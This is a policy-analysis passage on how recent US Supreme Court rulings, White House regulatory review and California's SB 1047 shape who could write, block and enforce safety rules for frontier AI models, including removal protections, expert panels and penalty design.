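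Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the same protection after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner. Courts at first applied the precedent broadly to multi-member boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Supreme Court has now overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three.

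### The rule for agencies that enforce the law

Chief Justice John Roberts based his reasoning on the first words of Article II of the Constitution, which give "the executive Power" to one president. He argued that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws and can answer for what they do only if he can remove them. In 1935, the Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts rejected those categories. Under *Slaughter*, an agency that carries out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, and the president must be able to dismiss its leaders at will.

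The FTC came under the rule because of three powers. It writes regulations with the force of law, it investigates companies and judges their conduct in its own proceedings, and it sues in federal court and chooses which remedies to seek. Roberts called each of these powers executive, so an agency with just one of them would probably fall under the rule too. A regulator that set binding safety standards for frontier models, ordered a developer to withdraw a model or sued over a breach would have the same kinds of power, and a board structure wouldn't exempt it.

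The ruling leaves some room for Congress to protect the members of bodies that cannot issue binding orders from dismissal. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and he drew on a 1976 decision under which investigating and informing may count as aids to Congress's own work. Congress could therefore try to protect the members of a body that tests models and publishes its findings. Such a body could make a dangerous result politically harder to ignore, but any order to act on that result would have to come from an official whom the president can dismiss.

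Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves this choice to Congress and the president, who had agreed to dozens of such agencies since the 19th century. A president often names the chair and can influence an agency through its budget, and the FTC's priorities changed with each of the last four administrations. In her view, for-cause protection balanced that influence with expertise. Roberts answered that shielding an agency from the president often just makes it more responsive to Congress. Both justices describe officials who respond to politicians, but they disagree over whether Congress may decide how responsive those officials are to the president.

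The dissent's most useful point for anyone designing an AI regulator is that a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can also weaken other safeguards. The president can get around a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut a long term short on any day. With enough dismissals, a five-member commission could shrink to its chair. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, says a statutory term without protection from dismissal sets "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor". Senate confirmation still works, but it controls only who is appointed.

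Congress could write for-cause protection into an AI law anyway and hope a later Court changes its mind. The regulator would probably survive but lose the protection. Roberts pointed out in *Slaughter* that in such cases the Court has usually struck out only the invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force. Legislators who would give a power to an independent commission, but never to the president, therefore need to say in the statute what should happen to that power if the courts strike down the protection.

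### Whether the ruling reaches technical staff

Most people who would judge a frontier model are civil servants, and their legal position is less certain than their leaders'. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reads the decision as leaving removal protections for inferior officers and civil servants undecided, but allowing for arguments against them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". She found it notable that the Court had mentioned no exception for civil service laws.

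A president can also reduce staff protection without a new court ruling. The law that shields employees from arbitrary dismissal doesn't cover certain confidential or policymaking positions, and the executive branch decides which jobs fall into those categories. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter* but wrote separately about its dangers, cited a 2026 regulation that added tens of thousands of positions to the exception. If officials added the engineers who design safety tests, those engineers could be fired for an unwelcome finding. Easier dismissal might bring the staff's aims closer to the head's, but it also makes it riskier for them to report bad news.

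### Could an AI regulator use the Federal Reserve's exception?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept its protection. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump became the first president in the bank's 111-year history to try to fire one, Lisa Cook, after a federal housing official accused her of mortgage fraud. The Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place an order that keeps Cook in office while her lawsuit continues.

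The immediate reason was procedural, as Trump hadn't given Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond or a deadline. Roberts, again writing for the majority in *Cook*, added that "cause" is a substantial threshold. Whether it is met depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and a president can't use "cause" as a pretext for replacing a governor with someone more congenial. The Court didn't decide whether the allegations against Cook meet that standard, and Trump may try again with a proper procedure.

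The constitutional reason matters more for AI. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and private stockholders chose most or all of their directors. The majority concluded that people who helped found the government accepted a central bank outside presidential control, and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. Trump's lawyers hadn't challenged the constitutionality of the for-cause removal protection, so the lower courts never examined it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) nevertheless describes the protection's validity as part of the Court's holding.

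An AI regulator has no such predecessor. Its supporters could borrow Alexander Hamilton's argument for the First Bank that the mere suspicion of political direction would ruin the bank's credit. Developers, foreign governments and the public might likewise distrust a safety ruling that a president could have dictated. This is a good policy argument, but people have long made similar ones for the FTC, and those did not protect its commissioners from removal. Sotomayor's dissent also lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies likely to lose their independence. If technical danger doesn't protect nuclear regulators, it is hard to see why it would protect AI regulators.

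Congress might instead give the job to the Federal Reserve itself. Roberts warned in a footnote to *Cook* that the decision doesn't suggest Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Frontier models have some connection to the Federal Reserve's work, because hackers could use them against banks. The Federal Reserve already supervises banks and might be able to regulate their use of frontier models. But deciding whether Anthropic or OpenAI may release a model to everyone is much further from setting interest rates.

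The exception's limits are still unclear. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, and whether it might support other exceptions. The majority didn't answer. A future Court could find another exception, but if a statute relied on one for its emergency powers, every order issued under those powers would be open to challenge until the justices ruled.

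### When a department head can make the appointment

If Congress can't stop the president from controlling a regulator's leaders, it might try letting lower-ranking experts, whom the president doesn't choose, make binding decisions. The Constitution allows this only if a superior controls the experts' work. Two rulings show how much control the superior must have.

*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned the Patent Trial and Appeal Board. The board is part of the Commerce Department, where the AI bills would also put their regulator. The secretary of commerce appoints the board's judges without a Senate vote. Three of them cancelled a patent held by the company Arthrex, and nobody above them in the executive branch could reverse the decision. The Supreme Court held that this was too much power for inferior officers. It left the judges in their jobs but gave the director of the Patent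 and Trademark Office, whom the Senate confirms, the power to review and change their decisions.

The director doesn't have to review every case and only needs the power to do so. When Arthrex asked for a review, the director's post was vacant. The commissioner for patents, whom the Senate had not confirmed, was temporarily filling in and denied the request. A federal appeals court accepted this in 2022, even though the earlier ruling had required a Senate-confirmed officer above the judges.

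*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned a panel much closer to what AI legislators might want. The US Preventive Services Task Force consists of 16 volunteer medical experts, and most private insurers must pay in full for the services it recommends most strongly. A Texas business with religious objections to covering HIV prevention drugs argued that the members needed Senate confirmation. The Court disagreed, six to three. It held that the members are inferior officers, who can be appointed without Senate confirmation, because the health secretary can dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it binds insurers.

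The statute described the task force's members and recommendations as independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure, but the majority didn't read those words as barring dismissal. Who made the appointments also mattered, because only a department head can fill such posts without Senate confirmation. The head of an agency inside the health department had originally chosen the members, but the health secretary ratified the appointments in 2023, and the Court found that the secretary had the power to make them.

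Suppose Congress wants a panel of computer scientists to set the computing threshold for frontier models and decide which safeguards are adequate. If the panel is part of the Commerce Department, the secretary must appoint its members. A bureau chief, such as the under secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act, can't appoint them because a bureau chief isn't a department head. A Senate-confirmed superior must also be able to overturn the panel's rulings. The case that the members are inferior officers is stronger if they can be dismissed at will, although in *Arthrex* the Court relied on a superior's power to review the patent judges' decisions and left their job protections in place. The same test applies to a single chief scientist with power to bind developers. If the panel only gives advice, most of these requirements don't apply, because the official who adopts the advice makes the binding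 decision.

### How review moves authority upwards

A right of review gives the superior formal authority over every ruling, but the superior's effective authority depends on what happens to the rulings he or she doesn't read. The head in the earlier example knew enough to judge 20 cases in 100. If a panel's rulings take effect unless the head objects, the panel settles most of the other 80. But a cautious head can block all 80 by doing nothing if every ruling needs a signature. *Arthrex* permits the first arrangement, because the patent director can let a decision stand without examining it. Congress can therefore leave experts with considerable effective authority, even though it can't give them the final say.

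Several things still push decisions upwards. If a secretary can dismiss panel members at will, they will consider what the secretary would accept before they rule, even in cases the secretary would never have noticed. Developers will also ask for review when they lose. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, each request raises the chance that the head is informed, but with the developer's version of the facts. No company has the same incentive to complain when a panel lets a dangerous model through. Review on request would therefore tend to correct excessive strictness more often than excessive leniency, unless the statute also let the panel's staff or an outside body request it.

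Congress can make overruling the panel harder, though not impossible, by requiring the head to publish written reasons, reply to the panel's evidence and act by a deadline. These requirements would not protect members from dismissal. The head could also reduce the need to overrule the panel by controlling when it meets. In July 2025, weeks after *Braidwood*, the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. postponed a scheduled meeting of the task force.

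Review is harder to arrange when a regulator must act quickly. The preventive services law puts at least a year between a recommendation and an insurer's duty to follow it, so the secretary has plenty of time to intervene. A regulator faced with a dangerous model might have only hours. An expert official could perhaps suspend the model at once while the secretary kept the power to lift the suspension, but the court in *Braidwood* stressed review before a decision took effect, and no court has tested an AI rule under which review comes afterward. The arrangement would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if the suspension expired after a short time and any extension needed the approval of a Senate-confirmed superior.

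### Does legal independence produce independence in practice?

These legal limits matter less if statutes have little effect on how officials behave. In *De facto independence after delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared 16 regulatory agencies in Western Europe. He measured their legal independence from their statutes, and their practical independence partly by surveying them about their dealings with politicians and the industries they regulated. He used fuzzy-set analysis, scoring the degree to which each agency belonged to categories such as "formally independent" and looking for combinations of conditions that accompanied an outcome.

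Maggetti found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators and the number of political actors able to block a change in policy helped explain which agencies acted independently.

In *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more favourable conclusion about statutes, finding that agencies with greater legal independence tended to be more independent in practice. Hanretty and Koop used a larger sample and statistical methods, and they inferred political interference from turnover among agency heads.

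The two results conflict less than they seem to. A condition can make an outcome more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it, and 16 cases are too few to detect a moderate tendency reliably. The measures also differ. Turnover data show dismissals but not whether agency heads keep their jobs by doing what ministers want, while survey results depend on how candidly officials describe their own position. Neither study can fully separate the effect of the law from its causes, since a government that intends to leave a regulator alone is also more likely to write a protective statute.

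Hanretty and Koop's finding seems the better guide to whether protection helps on average, but it applies poorly to frontier models. The agencies in these studies mostly oversaw established industries. An AI regulator would deal with a handful of developers that know far more about their products than it does, and with a White House that treats those products as a matter of national security. An age effect like the one Maggetti found would also put any regulator created now at a disadvantage.

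In a later study, *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries. Appointees were more likely to have ties to a governing party at agencies with more legal independence. Ministers who can't easily dismiss a regulator apparently take more care to choose a sympathetic one. A low dismissal rate might therefore mean that ministers picked loyal people at the start, which makes low turnover weaker evidence of independence.

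Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter* that the lack of formal removal protection had generally not prevented the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission from being independent in practice. A president could likewise choose not to fire an AI regulator's leaders at will, but the next president could abandon that restraint without breaking any law.

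## Who writes the rules, and who can change or block them?

A president who can dismiss a regulator's leaders may not need to, because the White House can also change the rules they write. Many people handle a federal rule before it takes effect, and most of them can weaken or delay it.

Suppose Congress has created an AI bureau in the Commerce Department and passed a statute requiring "adequate testing" for severe risks before a developer releases a frontier model. The bureau's engineers want to require five days of outside testing before launch, in which evaluators would switch off a new model's safeguards and see whether it could break into a simulated company network without human help.

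### From statute to courtroom

| Step | What happens to the test rule | Who can change, delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Congress orders or allows the bureau to write testing rules | Congress, which can also set a deadline or withhold money |
| Staff draft | Engineers choose the tasks, the length of the test and the pass mark | Technical staff and the superiors who set their priorities |
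| Legal review | Lawyers compare the draft with the statute | Lawyers in the bureau and the department, and the Attorney General |
| Approval | The bureau's director and the secretary of commerce accept the draft | Either of them, by refusing to sign |
| White House review | The president's regulatory office checks costs and benefits and consults other departments | That office, the other departments and the president |
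| Public comment | The bureau publishes the proposal and anyone can respond | The bureau, if developers or others persuade it |
| Final rule | Staff revise the text, the White House reviews it again and the secretary signs | The same officials as before, and Congress, by a resolution that the president signs |
| Court challenge | A developer or an advocacy group sues | Judges, and the Justice Department lawyers who choose the defence |

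The statute would probably give the rulemaking power to the secretary. *Subdelegating Powers* (2017) points out that agency heads formally hold such powers but delegate much of their authority within the agency. A secretary might let the bureau's director decide whether to have a test at all, and the director might let the engineers decide details such as the five days and the simulated network.

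*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) protects the engineers' contribution because it lets a court uphold an agency's action only for the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Magill and Vermeule argue that this shifts power from lawyers to scientists and other specialists, since lawyers can't supply a better reason after somebody sues. If the engineers picked five days because it seemed about right, the government will have to defend the choice on that basis. The bureau's lawyers therefore have good reason to question the engineers before the bureau acts.

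Political appointees can also get involved before a draft rule is finished. In 2007 President George W. Bush ordered agencies to name one of their presidential appointees as a regulatory policy officer, who would take part at every stage of rulemaking. Magill and Vermeule describe this as an open attempt to strengthen appointees relative to technical staff. President Barack Obama revoked the order two years later.

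Public comment gives developers influence but no veto. A developer might show that the test would take three weeks on its systems, or that the simulated network doesn't resemble any real network. The bureau must answer serious objections, or a court may strike down the rule. It can skip public comment in an emergency if it has good cause, as the aviation authorities did when they revoked foreign pilots' licences.

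The whole procedure can take years. Farber and O'Connell (2014) begin their account of modern rulemaking with a food safety law that President Obama signed in January 2011. The law gave the Food and Drug Administration one year to propose safety requirements, with input from two other departments. The agency published its main proposals in January 2013 and the final versions in late 2015. On that timetable, a test written for one generation of frontier models could reach developers several generations later. Engineers therefore have reason to put technical details in guidance, which they can revise more quickly, though guidance doesn't bind developers the way a rule does.

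### White House review

The president's regulatory office is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). President Ronald Reagan began requiring agencies to send it their major rules in 1981, and later presidents of both parties kept the system. OIRA decides which draft rules are "significant", and an agency normally can't publish those drafts until OIRA finishes its review, which can take 90 days or longer. Other departments also comment during the review, so the Pentagon could object to the test rule before the public sees it.

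Magill and Vermeule note that it is unclear whether OIRA has the final say when an agency refuses to give way. Agencies have no incentive to find out because the president has usually backed OIRA, so a secretary who wants to keep the job will normally negotiate.

The review focuses on whether a rule's benefits justify its costs. Magill and Vermeule expect this to strengthen an agency's mid-level economists and scientists, who can tell their superiors that a rule won't pass without rigorous analysis. The effect is harder to predict for frontier models, because a rule's benefits depend on the chance of events that have never happened.

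Suppose the test rule would cost developers $200 million a year, mostly through delayed launches, and the disaster it guards against would cost $500 billion. The rule's benefits cover its costs if it cuts the annual chance of that disaster by at least 1 in 2,500. An engineer who expects a cut of 1 in 1,000 will count $500 million in yearly benefits, while an OIRA economist who expects 1 in 10,000 will count $50 million. Nobody has the data to prove either wrong. Whoever chooses that estimate effectively decides whether the rule goes ahead, and OIRA can keep sending the draft back until it is satisfied with the choice.

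### Executive Order 14215

For decades, presidents exempted independent agencies such as the FTC from this review. President Trump ended the exemption on 18 February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). Independent agencies must now send OIRA their significant proposed and final rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promised "no carve-out for so-called independent agencies" except for monetary policy. The Federal Reserve can therefore set interest rates without OIRA review, but its rules for supervising banks, including any on how banks use frontier models, are subject to it.

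The order also gives the White House ways to influence an agency without acting on a particular rule. OMB sets performance standards for agency heads and reports to the president on their performance. It can adjust an agency's spending to suit the president's priorities, and forbid spending on a particular activity where the law allows. An AI commission could have a valid test rule but lack the money to build the simulated network. Each independent agency must also create a White House liaison post, and its chair must regularly consult the president's policy staff.

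Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No executive branch employee may present a contrary reading as the government's position, whether in a regulation, in guidance or in court, unless one of them permits it. If the Attorney General decided that "adequate testing" meant only tests by the developer, the bureau's lawyers could no longer support a rule requiring outside evaluators, however strong they thought the legal case was.

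The order states that it does not affect authority that a statute grants to an agency or its head. A commission would still have formal authority to issue the test rule, but in practice the White House would have much more authority over its contents.

Independent agencies had to begin sending rules to OIRA by 19 April 2025, and OMB issued instructions that month. The Democratic National Committee sued over Section 7, fearing that the president would dictate how the Federal Election Commission read election law. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because the party hadn't shown that the White House was about to do so. The biggest change since then is the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, which lets the president replace a commissioner who refuses to submit a rule. When Trump signed the order, a commissioner with for-cause protection might have refused and challenged any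 dismissal in court.

The extension doesn't affect a bureau inside Commerce, because OIRA already reviewed the rules of ordinary departments. It does matter to legislators who hoped a separate commission could write frontier model rules without White House approval.

### Lawyers, engineers and the end of deference

Courts affect a rule before anyone sues, because agencies write with judges in mind. Magill and Vermeule argue that each doctrine of judicial review gives some of an agency's employees more power relative to others. Their best example is *Chevron* (1984), a Supreme Court decision under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

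They draw on the law professor E. Donald Elliott, who observed that before *Chevron*, lawyers looked for the single best reading of a statute and could veto a policy that didn't match it. Under *Chevron*, the lawyers only marked out the range of reasonable readings, and scientists or political appointees chose among them. In the test rule, "adequate testing" might reasonably mean tests by the developer, by evaluators the developer hires, or by the government, and the engineers could have recommended whichever worked best.

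The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. King & Spalding's *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) lists six justices in the majority, with Chief Justice Roberts writing the opinion. Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. As the Cato Institute explains, he read its instruction that courts "decide all relevant questions of law" as ruling out deference to agencies. Judges must now work out the best reading of a statute themselves.

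According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers on their boats, arguing that the statute gave the agency no power to charge them. An AI regulator might face much the same dispute if its statute required outside evaluators for frontier models without specifying who pays them. A judge would now resolve it without deferring to the regulator.

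By Magill and Vermeule's reasoning, *Loper Bright* gives agency lawyers back much of the influence that *Chevron* took from them. The bureau's general counsel can tell the engineers that a court will probably read "testing" narrowly, and the engineers can no longer reply that a court would defer to any reasonable reading. The shift may be smaller than this suggests, because the Supreme Court hadn't deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016 and cautious lawyers had years to adjust. The engineers also keep their advantage on technical matters, such as how long a test should last, because *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes and doesn't change how courts review an agency's factual findings and policy choices.

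Courts apply "hard look" review to those policy choices. The agency must connect its evidence to its decision, and the president's preferences don't count as a justification. Magill and Vermeule say this may give more influence to lawyers, because they know what will convince a judge, or to scientists, because judges hesitate to question them. That hesitation encourages what the law professor Wendy Wagner called a "science charade", in which officials present a policy choice as a technical finding. This would be easy to do with the pass mark in the cyber test. Engineers can measure how often a model breaks in, but whether one success in 20 attempts is acceptable depends on how much risk the public should bear, and a political head could present that judgement as the engineers' finding.

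*Loper Bright* may also shift some decisions to lower-level officials. *United States v. Mead* (2001) had mostly reserved *Chevron* deference for interpretations that agencies reached through formal procedures. It denied deference to customs rulings, which 46 offices were issuing at a rate of 10,000 to 15,000 a year. Senior officials usually control the formal procedures, so the prospect of deference gave them a reason to make important interpretations themselves. *Loper Bright* removed that reason by ending *Chevron* deference.

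Congress can return some of the choice to the regulator by delegating it explicitly. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts accepted that a statute may give an agency discretion, for instance to do what is "appropriate", and that courts should then check only whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A statute that required "testing by whatever methods and evaluators the director considers appropriate" would leave a judge much less to decide than "adequate testing" would. Under Section 7 of the executive order, though, the Attorney General could still insist on a narrow reading. If that reading blocked the rule before publication, supporters of the test would have to petition for a rule and sue over a refusal, as Massachusetts did over greenhouse gases.

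### California's attempt to divide the work

California legislators tried several ways of dividing rulemaking power in *SB 1047*, a 2024 frontier model bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. An early version created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The division would review developers' annual compliance certificates, publish summaries and charge fees to cover its costs. In May 2024, the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 with the division in that department, according to Tech Policy Press.

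By June, the bill had placed the division in the Government Operations Agency, which handles much of the state's administration. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed putting the division under a new Board of Frontier Models and letting it update the definition of a covered model. The July draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gave the board five members and direct supervision of the division. The division's staff would write the threshold regulations, issue safety guidance, advise the Attorney General on possible violations and propose model jury instructions. These duties would have given a small specialist office influence over almost every stage, from which models the law covered to what a jury heard about a developer's precautions.

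The division was gone from the bill by late August. Anthropic had asked legislators in July to drop it, among other objections, and Wiener accepted many of the company's requests. The same amendments removed a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care". Developers would now send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the board and enlarged it to nine seats.

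| Seats | Who appoints | Required background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation | Open-source community |
| 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation | AI industry |
| 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation | AI safety |
| 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation | Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
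| 2 | Speaker of the Assembly | Academic expertise in AI |
| 2 | Senate Rules Committee | None stated |

Members couldn't take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The second condition would have kept employees with shares in a large developer out of the industry seat. Members could serve no more than eight years in a row, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at will. The governor chose five members, a majority of the board, and could dismiss them despite having no legal power to instruct them.

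The Government Operations Agency was to draft and issue three documents by 1 January 2027 and every year after that: regulations updating the computing thresholds, binding requirements for safety audits, and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. None could take effect without the board's approval. The audit requirements and the guidance also had to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, which would have given federal officials some influence over both. The governor also appoints the agency's secretary, and so would have had strong influence over both the drafting and the vote.

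A board that can only approve or reject proposals may have to accept a rule it would have written differently. Under the bill, the starting threshold was 10^26 operations, and it stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one. Suppose the board's middle member prefers about 3 × 10^26, halfway between 10^26 and 10^27 on a logarithmic scale, and judges other thresholds by their distance from that point on the same scale. An agency that wanted to regulate fewer models could propose a threshold just below 10^27. The middle member would vote for it, because rejection would keep the threshold at 10^26, which is slightly further from the member's preference. If the board could amend the proposal, it would choose about 3 × 10^26, and the law would also cover the models between the two figures. Members could bargain informally with the agency, but the bill gave them no power to write a threshold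 themselves if the agency proposed nothing.

The July design would have better suited a board with firm views, because the board would have directly supervised the people who wrote the rules. It would also have given the state a permanent group of specialists. The final version put experts on the board but gave the drafting to an agency with no dedicated frontier AI staff, and the bill did not require the board's experts to work full time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the final version still gave many people formal authority but made it less likely that any of them had studied the question closely.

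### The veto

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he questioned whether a law should single out models by their cost and computing power or by the risks they pose. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that most of the bill only required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

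Newsom described the board in a single sentence and didn't criticise its membership or powers. His main objection was to how the bill defined covered models, which the board and the agency had little power to change. They could revise the computing threshold every year, but a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from a covered model, and they couldn't change either figure. If a developer built a dangerous model from scratch for $20 million, the board couldn't bring it under the law. Legislators could have met the objection by letting officials define covered models by what the models can do, but that would have given unelected people far more control over which companies the law applied to.

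Legal Dive reports that Newsom accepted that California might need to act alone, but only on the basis of "empirical evidence and science". Wiener answered that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. His next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without a board. An earlier version let the Attorney General make some adjustments by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

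## Who decides whether to enforce a rule or stop a model?

Suppose the rule requiring five days of outside testing survives White House review and every court challenge, and a developer then releases a frontier model after only two days. The breach has no consequences until an official decides to act on it. Several people, often in different departments, have to agree before the developer pays anything.

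### The decisions inside enforcement

| Decision | Who usually holds it in the United States | Whom it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | Enforcement staff, with the head's or board's approval in large cases | Staff, because superiors seldom hear of cases that staff don't raise |
| Demand documents or testimony | The head or a board member; a judge can compel a company that refuses | The regulator, which learns what the developer knows |
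| Bring a case | The head, a board majority or the Justice Department | Whoever can refuse, because a refusal usually ends the matter |
| Settle | The officials who control the case, sometimes with a judge's approval | The political head and the developer, who both avoid a trial |
| Impose a penalty | A court in most serious cases, the agency in some | Judges, juries and trial lawyers |
| Order a stop | An official with an emergency power, or a judge | The official, if the order takes effect at once |

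At the FTC, a commissioner signs each civil investigative demand, the agency's form of subpoena, under a resolution the commission has adopted. Staff draft the demand and read what the company sends back. If the company refuses, the agency must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. For an AI regulator, the power to demand information may be the most valuable one short of a stop order, because it gives technical staff evidence that developers would otherwise keep to themselves.

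A company that wants to end a case may accept settlement conditions that no statute or regulation imposes, so the officials who negotiate the settlement can in effect write a rule for one developer.

Stopping a model differs from enforcing a rule because an official may be able to do it before anyone has proved a breach. Lutnick's suspension of Fable 5 took effect within hours, without a judge. Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would create emergency orders designed for AI.

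### Penalties, juries and the Justice Department

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided in its own proceedings that George Jarkesy and the investment adviser Patriot28 had broken securities law, and fined them $300,000. They argued that the Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution entitled them to a jury. The Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), according to SCOTUSblog's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy*.

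The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) sets out the test for when the right to a jury applies. The remedy matters most. A civil penalty is a punishment, and courts that sat with juries traditionally handled monetary punishment. The charge before the Court also resembled fraud, which those courts had long heard. Some disputes between the government and private parties fall outside the jury right, including those over immigration, patents and foreign commerce, but the Court warned against reading that exception too broadly.

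If a developer lied to customers about a safety test, the case would look much like *Jarkesy*. A developer that skipped two or three days of required testing has done nothing that an 18th-century court would recognise as a wrong, so the government might argue that the exception applies. Building an AI statute on that argument would be risky.

*Jarkesy* concerned fines, whereas orders to stop doing something traditionally came from courts of equity, which sat without juries. Congress could therefore probably let an AI regulator order a model's withdrawal in its own proceedings, even where fining the developer would require a jury.

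On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) penalty system by eight votes to one, which gives Congress one way to keep agency penalties. The FCC had assessed penalties against four phone companies over their handling of customers' location data, including about $80 million for T-Mobile and $57 million for AT&T. The Court upheld the system because the FCC can't collect the money itself. If a company doesn't pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury hears the whole case afresh. Until then the unpaid amount earns no interest, and the FCC may not hold it against the company in other proceedings.

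Under that design, an AI regulator could announce a $60 million penalty and the developer could ignore it. The Attorney General would then have formal authority over whether the penalty became binding. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the Justice Department might decline to pursue it because it had other priorities, too few lawyers or doubts about the evidence. Some commentators expect the added work for the department to be small. The engineers would also lose influence, because their findings would carry no legal weight at the new trial and they would have to persuade a jury as witnesses.

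Congress can instead give the regulator independent litigating authority, which lets its own lawyers sue. The FTC has a version of this authority: in many penalty cases, it must first offer the case to the Justice Department, and it may sue by itself if the department hasn't sued within 45 days. Independent litigation keeps the choice of cases with people who understand frontier models. But the president could still dismiss the regulator's leaders, and Executive Order 14215 would require its lawyers to follow the Attorney General's legal opinions.

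### Why courts rarely make a regulator act

Courts review fines closely but hardly ever review a decision not to seek one. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections, because it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused. A federal appeals court found the refusal irrational, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

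Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that courts should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce. He argued that an agency can't pursue every violation and knows better than a judge how to spend its limited resources. When it declines to act, it also isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property, and a court has no action to examine. He compared the choice to a prosecutor's decision not to indict.

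Congress can overcome the presumption by limiting the agency's choice. Rehnquist's example was a law on union elections, under which the labor secretary "shall investigate" a member's complaint and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. The drug law only authorised investigations. He also left open whether courts could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Justice William Brennan added bribery and violations of constitutional rights to the circumstances in which they might. Justice Thurgood Marshall would have let courts review every refusal, with some deference to the agency.

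Suppose the statute in the testing example says the bureau "may" seek penalties. Even with proof that the developer stopped testing after two days, a citizens' group couldn't get a court to order the bureau to bring a case. The danger of the technology is unlikely to change that. A brief published by the Department of Justice describes a court of appeals refusing to review the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision not to enforce, because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the agency's regulations supplied a clear enough standard. Massachusetts won against the Environmental Protection Agency because it challenged a refusal to make a rule, an issue *Heckler* expressly left open.

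A challenger must also show a concrete injury of its own. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has severely limited challenges to government inaction but insists that agencies can't disregard their statutory responsibilities.

The limits on who can sue favour a political head who prefers to do nothing. If the head stops a model, the developer and its customers can sue, as Legion LegalTech did 11 days after the Fable 5 order, but people who think the head should have stopped a model usually can't sue.

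### What a penalty is worth to a developer

If the maximum penalty were $1 million a day and a breach lasted 60 days, a court could order at most $60 million. If one breach in five led to that penalty, the expected penalty would be $12 million. A developer that earned an extra $30 million by releasing early would then gain $18 million, on average, by breaking the rule.

| Chance of a case at the maximum | Expected penalty | Expected net gain from the breach |
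|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $6 million | $24 million |
| 1 in 5 | $12 million | $18 million |
| 1 in 2 | $30 million | Zero |
| 4 in 5 | $48 million | A loss of $18 million |
| Certain | $60 million | A loss of $30 million |

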